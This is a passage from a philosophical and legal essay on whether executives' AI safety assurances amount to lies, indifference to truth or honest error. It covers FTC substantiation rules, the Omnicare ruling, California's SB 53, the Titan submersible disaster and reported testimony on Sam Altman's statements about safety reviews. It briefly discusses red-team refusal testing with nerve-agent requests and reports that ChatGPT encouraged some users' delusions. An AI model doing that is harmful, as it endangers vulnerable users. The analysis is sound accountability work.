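An executive's role requires much more of her than John's does, though nobody expects her to rerun the tests. She can find out who ran them, what they tested for and what failed, and she can ask the head of testing to approve the exact sentence she plans to say. This might take twenty minutes. A shop assistant who heard her speech and told his family that the model was safe would have a much weaker duty to check, since he had no way to see the results. Bullshit is also easier to recognise in companies than in people in conversation, because a regulator can ask a company to produce the evidence it had on the day it gave the assurance.

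A weakness of the reply is that if the customs of a conversation set the standard, an industry could lower it by being careless for long enough. Once everyone expected launch announcements to rest on almost no evidence, the fourth executive would meet the standard. The philosopher Olav Gjelsvik thinks the rules of assertion require speakers to know what they assert. Moberger raises the related objection that astrology would be bullshit even if those rules were less strict. Supporters of the view should probably say that the danger to the people affected sets the standard for a safety assurance, whatever speakers and hearers have become used to.

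### When no test can show that a model is safe

Requiring executives to have adequate evidence is easy when everyone agrees on what counts as adequate. Engineers have established ways of testing whether a bridge will carry a given load, but there may be no accepted method for assessing the safety of a new AI model, especially the claim that it will not contribute to a catastrophe.

Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, and it refuses every time. A model that complied with 1 in 100 such requests would have about a 5 percent chance of refusing all 300 (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the true compliance rate is below 1 in 100. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in a million, they would need about three million tests, all ending in refusal. Even then, the calculation assumes that real requests resemble the tests,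 and a determined criminal will try things the testers never thought of.

On a strict version of the view, nobody could then properly say "our model is safe". Even the second executive would be at fault, although her tests were as good as anybody's. This seems unfair to her if her audience understood "safe" to mean that the model had passed the best tests available, but less so if they took her to mean that no disaster would happen.

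But she could say more than "we do not know." She could say that the model refused all 300 requests, that outside experts had designed half of them, and that nobody had tested what happens when users retrain the model. She might have excellent evidence for each of these claims. She could also estimate the remaining risk and explain how she reached that estimate, so that other people could dispute it.

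Saying "we do not know" can also mislead. If the model had complied with 40 of the 300 requests, an executive who said that nobody knew whether it was dangerous would be hiding what the testers had found. If nobody had run any tests, the same words might suggest that the company had looked and could not tell. "As far as we know" has the same problem, because a company that has never tried to find out can always say it truthfully. A duty to hedge therefore does little good unless the speaker also has a duty to investigate.

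Admitting uncertainty about a model's safety does not make it acceptable to release the model. An executive might honestly say that she does not know whether her company's model could help someone start a pandemic, and then sell it anyway. She would not have reassured anyone without evidence, but selling the model might be a much worse wrong.

### Evidence before advertising

American advertising law already follows a similar principle. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before they publish it. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation. The FTC asked for public comments on its rules in 1983 and then confirmed the requirement in a policy statement.

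The FTC reasons that an advertiser who makes an objective claim at least implies that it has a reasonable basis for the claim. Consumers would be less likely to rely on the claim if they knew the advertiser had none. An unsupported claim is therefore deceptive whatever the advertiser believed. Grice's maxim leads to much the same conclusion, but the FTC can also take companies to court over unsupported claims.

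An advertiser who writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove it. When an advertisement does not suggest any particular level of support, the FTC decides how much evidence is reasonable by considering:

- the type of claim
- the product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of getting the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

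Officials can use these factors to apply the reply to Cova. If an AI model might help someone make a weapon, the consequences of a false claim would justify demanding a lot of evidence. The last factor is harder to apply if the experts disagree or say that no existing test could support the claim. In either case, an advertiser would take less risk by describing its tests than by calling the model safe.

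The rule also applies to advertisers who turn out to be right. Suppose the fourth executive's assurance appears in an advertisement when her company has no reasonable basis for it, and outside researchers later find that the model is safe. She would not be liable for deceit, but the FTC says later proof does not excuse a company that lacked evidence when it made the claim. The FTC therefore agrees with Clifford that a lucky speaker still broke the rule. However, it adds that bringing a complaint is often inappropriate if the claim has proved true, partly because its resources are limited.

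The FTC requires a company to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis. The fifth executive had good evidence but arguably did not rely on it, since she would have spoken without it. In practice, though, an investigator who found thorough tests in the company's files would be unlikely to ask whether she cared about them.

Advertisers can also imply claims they would not state outright. Johnson describes a commercial in which cheerleaders mob a boy who is wearing TAG Body Spray. Johnson thinks the commercial is meant to persuade teenagers that the spray will make them more attractive, though nobody believes they will be mobbed, and doubts the company had any evidence for that implied claim. The FTC requires substantiation for implied claims when consumers could reasonably understand an advertisement to make them. However, its policy covers objective claims in advertising. Vague slogans can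 be exempt as puffery, and an executive's answer to a legislator is not obviously an advertisement.

### What "we believe" implies

Executives often state safety assurances as beliefs. In the Ford case, the Sixth Circuit held that investors could sue over such an opinion only if the speaker did not believe it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. et al. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) gave some investors another argument. Omnicare, a pharmacy services provider, had told investors that it believed its contracts complied with the law. It said so in a registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

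The U.S. Supreme Court held that an opinion can imply facts about the inquiry behind it. If those facts are untrue and the company does not say so, the opinion misleads by omission. The Court's example, which the law firm Proskauer quotes, is a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. Investors know that legal opinions can be wrong, but they still expect them to rest on more than "mere intuition, however sincere". The law firm Seyfarth extends the point to opinions about a drug's effectiveness, which investors would expect medical professionals to have checked.

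An AI company that wrote "we believe our model is safe" in a registration statement would presumably imply that people who know how to test models had examined this one. The fourth executive could not defend the statement by citing her vague feeling that the model was fine. The third could say that she had made some inquiry, but a court might well ask whether skimming a summary was the kind of inquiry investors expected.

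The U.S. Supreme Court's decision also protects companies, since it said that an opinion is not misleading simply because the company knows a fact that weighs against it. According to Hunton's *US Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Liability for Opinions*, a company does not necessarily have to disclose that one lawyer out of many had doubts. Investors must also read the opinion together with any hedges and disclaimers around it.

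This is sensible for legal opinions but could be risky for AI safety. If nineteen lawyers approve a contract and one objects, the nineteen are probably right. But if only one tester in twenty gets nerve agent instructions out of a model, that tester is right about the model, because a criminal needs only one method that works. An opinion that left out the tester's result would probably still be misleading, since the result would be hard to reconcile with calling the model safe, but a company that saw the tester as a lone dissenter might not realise this.

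The investors in *Omnicare* sued under a law that exists to protect people who buy shares, and that law covers registration statements. Most safety assurances appear outside registration statements, and the public's interest in whether a model is safe differs from an investor's interest.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

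The exception in SB 53 requires a developer's statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable. The second executive, who relied on careful tests, would have a good case for it. The third spoke in good faith, but she would have trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on a glance at a summary. Her honest belief would clear her of fraud, but it is not enough under SB 53. The fourth executive would fail on reasonableness, so nobody would need to decide whether her vague feeling about the model amounted to good faith.

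If her model happened to be safe, the result would be less certain because her statement would not be false. A court would have to decide whether she had misled people by implying that someone had checked. The reasoning in *Omnicare* would support finding that she had, although it comes from a different area of law. The FTC's rule is stricter here because a company can break it with a true claim.

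Under SB 53, the hardest cases depend on what counts as "reasonable". A developer could argue that it ran the best tests available and that nobody could have done more. That would be a good defence of a statement describing the tests and their limits, but a weaker defence of a flat statement that a model poses no catastrophic risk, because running the best available tests does not make it reasonable to claim more than they can show.

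## How an indifferent assurance can be told from a sincere one

We know why the fourth executive calls her model safe only because she is invented. A real executive's reasons are much harder to establish. Officials applying SB 53 or the FTC's rule can often avoid having to establish them, because those rules mostly concern what evidence the speaker had. But anyone who thinks indifference is a separate wrong, whether worse or milder than lying, needs a way to tell an indifferent speaker from a sincere but careless one.

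### What the speaker would have said

Stokke and Fallis state their test as two conditions about what a speaker would have done. A speaker who says something, which they call p, is not guided by the truth if both of these hold:

- If she believed that p is true, she would say p for reasons R.
- If she believed that p is false, she would say p for reasons R.

A speaker is indifferent to the truth only if she would have used the same words for the same reasons whether her statement was true or false. Jerry lies when he says he had dinner with his mother, but he is still guided by the truth, because he would have had a different reason for mentioning a real dinner.

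The four executives come out as follows.

| Executive | If she believed the model safe | If she believed it unsafe | Guided by the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: read the failed tests | Says so because the tests went well | Says it is safe to hide the failure | Yes, though she is lying |
| Second: relied on careful tests | Says so because of the tests | Does not say it is safe | Yes |
| Third: skimmed a summary | Says so because of the summary | Does not say it is safe | Yes |
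| Fourth: read nothing | Says so because the launch requires it | Says it is safe because the launch requires it | No |

The first executive passes only because we assumed that she lies the way Jerry does. She would have failed if she were like Louise, the umbrella seller. The fourth executive has no belief about her model, but the test can still apply to her, because both conditions concern what she would do if she had a belief. The fifth executive, whose lawyers made her read the tests, also fails.

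### What failing the test means for trust

Anyone who fails this test would have said p even if she had believed it false, and that would have been a lie. Listeners therefore cannot give her the remaining trust that Webber thinks a bullshitter keeps. A speaker who doesn't know whether p is true, but would stop saying it if she learned it was false, does deserve that trust, but she passes the test. So the speaker who best fits Webber's ranking is not indifferent to the truth in Stokke and Fallis's sense.

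Passing the test does not make someone trustworthy either. Stokke and Fallis imagine a friend telling Jerry that Jerry would have lied to get out of the invitation anyway. They think the friend would be calling Jerry untrustworthy in general, not a bullshitter.

A listener deciding whether to rely on an executive's safety assurance can ask whether she would have given it even if she had believed it false. This is a simpler question than why she gave it. If she would have called every model safe, her statement is no evidence that this one is. Her reasons matter more to someone who wants to know what to blame her for.

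### Mixed motives

People rarely say something only because it is true. Stokke and Fallis accept this and point out that speakers also want to persuade, comfort or advise. An executive might call a model safe both because it passed its tests and because she wants to launch it. If it had failed, she might still have called it safe, but only because she wanted to launch it. On a strict reading she is guided by the truth, because her reasons would have changed with the test results, even though she didn't need those results to make the claim. Stokke and Fallis say in a note that even Jerry would arguably be bullshitting if avoiding the dinner was his overriding aim, which suggests that they would look at which motive was stronger.

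In *Bullshit activities*, Easwaran (2023) treats bullshit as a matter of degree. On his account, honest speakers and liars both mainly want their hearers to trust their honesty and so believe what they say. His examples of bullshitters include a corporate spokesperson who announces the company's disapproval of systemic racism mainly to make the company look respectable. Another is a party supporter who cares about health policy and tells a voter worried about housing costs that the party will lower them, with no idea whether it will.

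The fourth executive is like the party supporter. An executive who signed a safety form only because a regulator required it, and did not care whether anyone believed it, would be more like the spokesperson. Easwaran describes a similar case, in which many Californian businesses for decades put up signs warning of cancer-causing chemicals because state law required them to, without expecting customers to be more careful.

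For a speaker with mixed aims, Easwaran suggests measuring how strong the other aim is, how weak the wish to be believed is, or the ratio of the two. He notes that these measures may give different results, and he does not explain how to make them. He also thinks that bullshitters do not always know they are bullshitting, because people are not perfectly aware of their own states of mind. An executive who honestly tells a legislator why she called the model safe could therefore be wrong about her own reasons.

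The two accounts disagree about the founder who is certain that her models are safe but never opens a test report. She is indifferent on Stokke and Fallis's account but honest on Easwaran's, provided she mainly wants people to believe her. An investigator applying Easwaran's definition would need to know what she believed and wanted, while one applying Stokke and Fallis's would need to know what she would have done in other circumstances.

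### Speakers who believe what suits them

Suppose an executive would never call a model safe if she thought it was dangerous, but she never thinks so because she finds a reason to dismiss every bad result. She passes the test, because if a result did convince her that the model was dangerous, she would not call it safe. The executive who told her head of testing to put nothing in writing might also pass, if she did it because she could not bring herself to lie. Evidence has little effect on the beliefs behind their assurances.

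Stokke and Fallis also explain their test in terms of nearby possible worlds, which are roughly the ways things could easily have gone. On this version, the condition about disbelief holds if the speaker says p for reasons R in every nearby world where she believes p is false. There may be no such worlds for a stubborn executive, because she could not easily have come to believe that her model was unsafe. The condition then holds trivially, and she fails the test. But a person who is certain of something for excellent reasons would also fail, which seems wrong. The test works better if we imagine the closest case in which the speaker does change her mind, however unlikely, and the stubborn executive then passes again.

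An executive's beliefs about safety should depend on test results, and her assurances should depend on her beliefs. An indifferent executive gives assurances without regard to what she believes. An executive who believes what suits her does say what she believes, but her beliefs don't depend on the results. Outsiders will have trouble telling the two apart, because in both cases the results can change while the assurance stays the same.

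### Signs that an outsider can check

Companies keep records and give many assurances, so an investigator can look for occasions when the evidence changed and check whether the wording changed too. This comparison substitutes for a direct test, since nobody can repeat a launch with worse test results to see what the executive says.

The first question is whether she saw the results, or asked for them, before she spoke. If emails show that she first received them a week after the announcement, she may still have been sincere. She may have relied on the head of testing, whom she had good reason to trust and who told her in a corridor that everything had gone well, or she may have been lazy, like the third executive. Even if she did read the results, they may not have mattered to her, as the fifth executive shows.

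Investigators can also compare the wording of assurances about different models. If a company used the same sentence for a model that passed every test and for one that failed a third of them, the results probably had little effect on the wording. A long series of assurances can also be evidence of indifference, even when each one looks reasonable. Suppose one in five of a company's models fails its tests, and its head has called the last twenty models safe. If she said this only about models that passed, all twenty must have passed, which has about a 1 percent chance (0.8^20 ≈ 0.01). Ten passes in a row have about an 11 percent chance, so a short record proves little.

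This calculation assumes that each model is tested only once. If the company repaired every failed model and tested it again before release, all twenty assurances could be true. If it did not, the record still would not show whether the executive was indifferent or lying, because an executive who knowingly covered up every failure would have given the same assurances.

Sometimes a company tells different audiences different things. An executive might say in an interview that a model is safe in the same month her company warns investors it could cause serious harm. The warning shows that somebody at the company had thought about the danger. If she had read it, she is more likely to have been lying than indifferent, but she may have signed what the lawyers wrote without reading it. The difference may also be innocent, because companies list remote risks in such documents to protect themselves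 from lawsuits, and an interview may leave time for only a sentence.

A company's response to a request for evidence can also help show whether its assurance was sincere. If the assurance rested on tests, the company should have results that predate it. If its staff start looking for tests only after a reporter calls, the assurance probably rested on something else. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the company may have trade secrets or may fear that publishing a model's answers about nerve agents would help a criminal. Refusing even to show the results to a regulator in confidence would be more suspicious, though a liar would have as much reason to refuse as an indifferent speaker.

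These signs don't help much in telling an indifferent executive from one who believes what suits her, but how each responds to bad news may be more useful. An indifferent speaker can accept in private that the tests went badly and still give her assurance, since she never based it on the results. A speaker who needs to believe her own assurance has to explain the results away or avoid the people who bring them. But a liar who fears a leak also has a reason to get rid of those people.

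### A chief executive who dived in his own submersible

On 18 June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. The pilot was Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, which built it. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025), Rush made sustained efforts to present Titan as indestructible, which gave passengers and regulators a false sense of safety.

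Rush risked his own life on the dive, which is strong evidence that he believed the hull would hold. But it does not show that he believed everything he said about it. A man who thinks he has a one in a hundred chance of dying may still dive, as some mountaineers accept similar odds, but he would be lying if he told his customers that the vessel was indestructible. Even if Rush believed his assurances, he may have been indifferent to whether they were true. His dive suggests that he would not have boarded a hull he expected to fail, but he might still have gone on reassuring other people about it.

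OceanGate's paperwork was more cautious than the assurances of its chief executive, Stockton Rush. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, passengers had to sign a waiver that mentioned death nine times and said that no regulatory body had certified the submersible. The company usually discussed the terms in detail only after passengers had paid and travelled to join the expedition. By 2023, most were paying $250,000. OceanGate therefore told different audiences different things, but its lawyers may have wanted the waiver to sound frightening regardless of what Rush believed.

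The waiver also said that Titan had made fewer than 90 dives and that 13 of them had reached the depth of the Titanic. But OceanGate had built two hulls and scrapped the first, and the hull the passengers were about to enter had made only 35 dives. Before it first carried passengers to the wreck, at 3,840 metres, it had made 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres. The board called the company's dive count intentionally misleading.

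However, 35 is fewer than 90, so the sentence was true, and the figure of 13 was correct for the new hull. If the board is right about the intention, the writer was keeping track of the facts, much as Carson's evasive professor did, and was not indifferent to them. OceanGate numbered the dives of both hulls in a single series, so the writer may instead have copied a running total without thinking.

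### How Rush treated warnings

Rush's response to criticism could fit either indifference or stubborn belief. In January 2018 he met with his director of marine operations, who had inspected the first hull and had concerns about its safety. The U.S. Coast Guard quotes Rush as saying that the director's idea of the correct way to do things was "fundamentally opposite" to his own, and that he would not force anyone to join his "religion". OceanGate fired the director soon afterwards. The director complained to the federal workplace safety agency that he had lost his job for raising safety concerns, and OceanGate responded with a lawsuit, according to CBS News' *Titan submersible owner OceanGate used "intimidation tactics" to avoid scrutiny before implosion*. The word "religion" suggests conviction more than indifference, but also that Rush did not expect evidence to change his mind.

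In April 2019 an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking during a test dive in the Bahamas. He warned Rush that the hull might have a flaw that could spread, but Rush continued the dives. The U.S. Coast Guard reports that the director of engineering then refused to approve that summer's Titanic expedition, and that an inspection in May found a large crack. OceanGate fired the director too. It used the cracked hull for at least one more dive with people on board, and retired it only after tests at a specialist facility confirmed that it was unfit for deep water.

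In June 2019 OceanGate wrote to its customers that it had cancelled the expedition because the operator of its support ship had withdrawn. The letter did not mention the crack, and the board concluded that OceanGate was deliberately concealing it. Rush already knew about the crack, since he had suggested repairing the hull within three weeks. Whatever he believed about the repair, the company was hiding something it knew, which the fourth executive does not do.

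### The alarm that Rush said he would trust

One of Rush's assurances was specific enough to compare with what happened later. Titan's monitoring system recorded noises from the carbon fibre hull and measured how much the hull deformed under pressure. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, Rush said several times that the system would give ample warning of danger if the hull started making noises after it had gone quiet.

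The hull did go quiet during the 2021 expedition. In July 2022, passengers heard a loud bang as Titan neared the surface after its eightieth dive, and the monitoring system recorded far more noise that season than in the previous one. Rush had said in advance that such noise would be a warning. The increase was in OceanGate's own dive log, and the board thought that noticing it did not take great engineering expertise. OceanGate took passengers back to the wreck in 2023 without meaningfully analyzing the data or properly inspecting the hull.

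The board wrote that the readings were "either not reviewed, misunderstood, or willfully ignored", and these possibilities lead to different judgments of Rush. If he never looked at the readings because they had no bearing on what he was going to say, he was like the fourth executive. If he looked and misunderstood, he was sincere but incompetent or careless. If he suspected what they meant and avoided finding out, he was wilfully blind.

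There is good evidence that OceanGate misunderstood its monitoring data. The U.S. accident investigators at the NTSB (2025) listed the company's flawed analysis of the data among the safety issues. According to the U.S. Coast Guard board, one flaw was that OceanGate examined how the strain on the hull changed over time, when comparing it with depth would have shown that the hull was behaving differently after the eightieth dive. By 2023 the company's engineering team consisted of an electronics engineer, an electronics technician and a software engineer, so it is not surprising that they missed this.

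The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that OceanGate had never tested whether the noise-monitoring system would consistently give enough warning. So Rush's assurance lacked a sound basis even before the bang. The Canadian investigators also found that power dynamics and social and psychological factors had hindered the company's handling of risk. This could help explain how Rush sincerely went on believing in the hull, since his staff had seen what happened to people who contradicted him.

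Other evidence suggests that Rush did not want to know whether the hull was safe. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, Titan's crew had a 105-point checklist before each dive and a 29-point one afterwards, but neither included inspecting the hull or checking the monitoring system. Rush also left the post of director of engineering vacant for the 2023 season. The Coast Guard's investigation board believes he did this so that nobody could block the expedition, as the first director had done in 2019. That is plausible, but OceanGate was also short of money, having asked employees to go without pay for a time, and the previous director had left only in February.

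Rush seems to have been more like Clifford's shipowner, who talked himself out of his doubts, than like the fourth executive, although unlike the shipowner, Rush went to sea with his passengers. The board attributes some of his decisions to overconfidence, which is a fault in what he believed. According to the BBC's *Titan implosion that killed all five on board was 'preventable', says report*, investigators found that his negligence had contributed to the other four deaths, and said that if he had survived they would have recommended referring him to the Justice Department for possible criminal offences.

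If that reading is right, his assurance about the monitoring system was negligent or wilfully blind. It was indifferent in Stokke and Fallis's sense only if he would have given it for the same reasons after losing faith in the system, and he is no longer alive to ask. The 2019 letter gives some reason to suspect he would have, because his company had already hidden a crack he knew about. But hiding a crack is different from assuring people that the hull is safe, and OceanGate did eventually retire the cracked hull.

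## What the record shows about AI leaders' safety assurances

Unlike Stockton Rush, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has had to answer questions about his honesty under oath. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid", and took him back five days later after most of the staff threatened to leave. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued Altman and others, alleging that they had betrayed the company's charitable purpose. A federal court in Oakland heard the case in the spring of 2026, including many details of Altman's dismissal and return.

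Two of the accusations against Altman concern safety approvals. His accusers claim he told colleagues that new features had passed a safety review, or that a model did not need one. They do not claim that he called a model safe, which our four executives did. Such statements still work as safety assurances, because a board member who hears them will probably stop asking about the risks. But a chief executive who has no belief about whether a model is safe usually has some belief about what a committee decided or what a lawyer told him. Pure indifference, without any belief either way, is therefore less likely here than in the case of the fourth executive.

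### Three features and one approval

OpenAI shared a safety committee with Microsoft, its largest investor. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. The article summarises an excerpt from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders' accounts.

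If the account is right, Altman's statement was false, but the account does not establish what he had seen. If he had read the committee's decisions, he was lying. If someone on his staff had told him that the committee had approved all three features, he made an honest error, or a negligent one if he had reason to doubt it. He may also have considered approval a formality and described it as complete, much as the tramway directors did with the Board of Trade's consent. Or he may have said "approved" to move the board on to the next item, in which case he was indifferent to the truth.

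Toner has since made a broader accusation. According to Silicon UK, she said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it "basically impossible" to know how well those processes were working. Repeated mistakes about one subject are harder to excuse than a single mistake, but their direction also matters. Altman would seem confused if he had sometimes told the board that an approved feature was still waiting for approval, whereas he would seem to have had a purpose if every mistake made the company look more careful than it was. However, an optimist's honest mistakes also tend to make things look better than they are.

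Other complaints are about silence. According to Hagey's account, Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Silence alone is neither lying nor bullshitting, since both require saying or at least implying something, but it can make an earlier assurance more misleading. Directors who heard that the committee had approved three features would naturally assume that nobody was testing GPT-4 without its permission.

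### What the lawyers were supposed to have said

The second accusation comes from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's legal team had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, Murati answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

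Hagey's excerpt in The Wall Street Journal identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. It adds that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, accused Altman in court of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*.

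Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. He put this to David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, who said that a board could not accept such conduct. But Piedmont Exedra explains that Schizer assumed Molo would prove his facts, so Schizer's opinion is not evidence that they are true. Murati's answer does not settle whether there was a review either, because Altman could have been wrong about what the lawyers had said even if the safety board eventually reviewed the model.

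Her "no" is also ambiguous. People say that someone "wasn't telling the truth" when they mean that he lied, but also when they mean only that what he said was false. Murati could learn from the lawyer that the statement was false, but not what Altman believed when he made it. Lying, indifference to truth and honest error would each require a different state of mind, and different evidence to support it.

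| If the statement was | Altman would have | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| A lie | Believed that the lawyers had not cleared the model | A message telling him that it needed a review |
| An honest error | Believed that they had, after taking reasonable care | A message from a lawyer that reads like a clearance |
| A negligent error | Believed that they had, because of some vague remark | A conversation about reviews in general that did not mention this model |
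| Indifferent | Said it for the same reasons whatever he believed | Similar claims about other launches, whatever the lawyers had advised |

A calculated lie is a little less likely because Murati could find out what the lawyer had said just by asking him. Frankfurt's liar has to fit a falsehood into the truths around it, and this one fitted badly. A sincere misunderstanding could explain why Altman cited someone so easy to reach, as could a habit of saying whatever moves a conversation along without thinking about whether it would survive checking. Still, people do tell clumsy lies, and many employees would not check what their chief executive told them.

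### Altman's reply

In court, Altman denied being a liar. *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’* (Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco) reports that he called the events around his dismissal "misunderstandings" and said "I was not trying to deceive the board". Molo listed four former colleagues who had testified that Altman had lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed with them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree.

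Altman's denial, if true, rules out an intention to deceive the board, but not indifference to the truth. The fourth executive, who read nothing, could sincerely deny trying to deceive the public about her model.

Molo also asked whether Altman had misled people in business. According to DW, Altman first replied that he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson, and then, when Molo pressed him, said "I do not think so". People can easily answer questions about their character by describing themselves, which would be harder with a specific question such as "Which lawyer told you that, and when?"

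Remembered wording can be unreliable, even in reports of the trial. When Molo asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice, but "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). That difference hardly matters, but the accusations about safety approvals depend on the exact words of conversations more than two years before the trial. If Altman had said that the lawyers "should be fine with" skipping the review, he would have been making a prediction, and Murati might honestly have remembered it as a report of what they had decided.

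### "Lying" and "unconstrained by truth"

Altman's critics accuse him of different things. In remarks reported by Fortune (2024), Toner accused him of withholding information, misrepresenting events and, in some cases, "outright lying to the board". McCauley described a "culture of lying". In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based partly on memos by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

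Insiders have also described Altman as "unconstrained by truth", which is a different charge. Even a liar can be guided by the truth, as Jerry was when he invented a dinner with his mother. A speaker unconstrained by the truth is much closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter, even if the insiders who used the phrase had never read Frankfurt and meant only that Altman lied a great deal.

Some of the testimony fits this second charge better than the first. Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Suppose a chief executive tells her head of safety at ten o'clock that a launch will wait for a review, and at eleven tells her head of sales that it won't. If she learned nothing in between, she cannot have believed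 both statements. If she knew the launch would go ahead, she lied to the head of safety and told the head of sales the truth, though perhaps only because he wanted to hear it. If she hadn't decided, she had no belief to express to either of them. In both cases, who was listening would have predicted what she said better than her plans would.

Toner similarly testified that the board was concerned Altman was "inserting words into other people's mouths" to get people to do what he wanted. Both disputed assurances fit this description, since he allegedly reported a committee's decision in one and a lawyer's advice in the other. If Toner is right about the purpose, he resembles Louise, the umbrella seller, whom Stokke and Fallis now tentatively count as both lying and bullshitting. The two descriptions of Altman could therefore both be true of the same remark.

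Altman has offered a milder explanation of his behaviour. After the New Yorker article appeared and someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he published a statement that called the article "incendiary". "I am not proud of being conflict averse," he wrote, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman's weekend*, and he said he had handled himself badly in the conflict with the old board.

He did not say that avoiding conflict had led him to make false statements. Even if it had, that would not show he was innocent. Someone who dislikes arguments may report the facts accurately unless they would start a quarrel, and then lie, as Jerry does. Or he may say whatever will keep each colleague happy, regardless of the facts, which is indifference to the truth. His motive is kinder than a wish to sell umbrellas, but a board deciding whether a feature is ready still needs the truth.

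If the accounts of the two assurances are accurate, Altman twice wrongly told colleagues that safety checks had been satisfied or did not apply. Both could have been honest errors if he was misinformed each time despite taking reasonable care, which is possible, particularly in a company growing as fast as OpenAI was. The public evidence does not rule out negligence, lying or indifference either. Deciding between these explanations would require records of what he had read and heard before he spoke.

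### The interests of the accusers

Most of Altman's accusers had something to gain. Murati, Sutskever and Amodei have each founded their own AI company. Musk owned a competitor and wanted the court to remove Altman from OpenAI's leadership. Zilis works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Toner and McCauley do not run competing companies, but they voted to dismiss Altman, and the vote looks better if he lied to them.

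Commercial rivalry cannot explain everything, however. Hagey reports that Murati, Toner and Sutskever began documenting Altman's conduct before the board dismissed him, when Murati and Sutskever still worked for OpenAI and had no competing companies to promote. Office politics might explain some of it, since Murati briefly got Altman's job. But she also testified that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the board to justify its decision more fully. Sutskever voted to bring him back and said that he regretted the dismissal. Witnesses deserve a little more trust when they say things that hurt their own side, as Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher called by Musk's side, did when she said that xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI.

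The accusers are not all separate sources. Sutskever said in a deposition that he got many of the screenshots in his memo from Murati, so directors who read the memo would also have learned of those incidents through her. Four people repeating what Murati told them about a lawyer are no better evidence of what the lawyer said than Murati herself. Toner's discovery about the three features seems more independent, because she was on the board that received the assurance.

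The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, wrote that the firm had "rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They had an interest in defending the chief executive they worked with. But Toner had also told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. These statements do not resolve the questions about the two assurances, because a director can lose trust in someone over what he said about a safety review without thinking that the model was dangerous.

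The trial also did not settle whether Altman believed what he said about the lawyers. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The court did not have to decide what Altman believed, because the claims were about OpenAI's charitable mission and its change into a business.

### A claim that ChatGPT's mental health problems were under control

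Altman has also given safety assurances to the public. In 2025 OpenAI restricted what ChatGPT would discuss, after a lawsuit over a sixteen-year-old's suicide and reports that the chatbot had encouraged some users' delusions. On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could therefore safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He said the company would allow erotica for verified adults from December. After criticism, he added that ChatGPT would still treat users in a mental health crisis differently from other users.

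On 27 October, OpenAI published estimates that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI also reported testing an updated model, launched on 3 October, on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The new model gave the responses OpenAI wanted 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the earlier version.

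The next day The New York Times published an essay by Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI. He doubted that the company had fixed the problem and asked it to prove that it had. He pointed out that OpenAI had said how common signs of crisis were but not how common they had been a few months earlier, so readers could not tell whether fewer users were in trouble.

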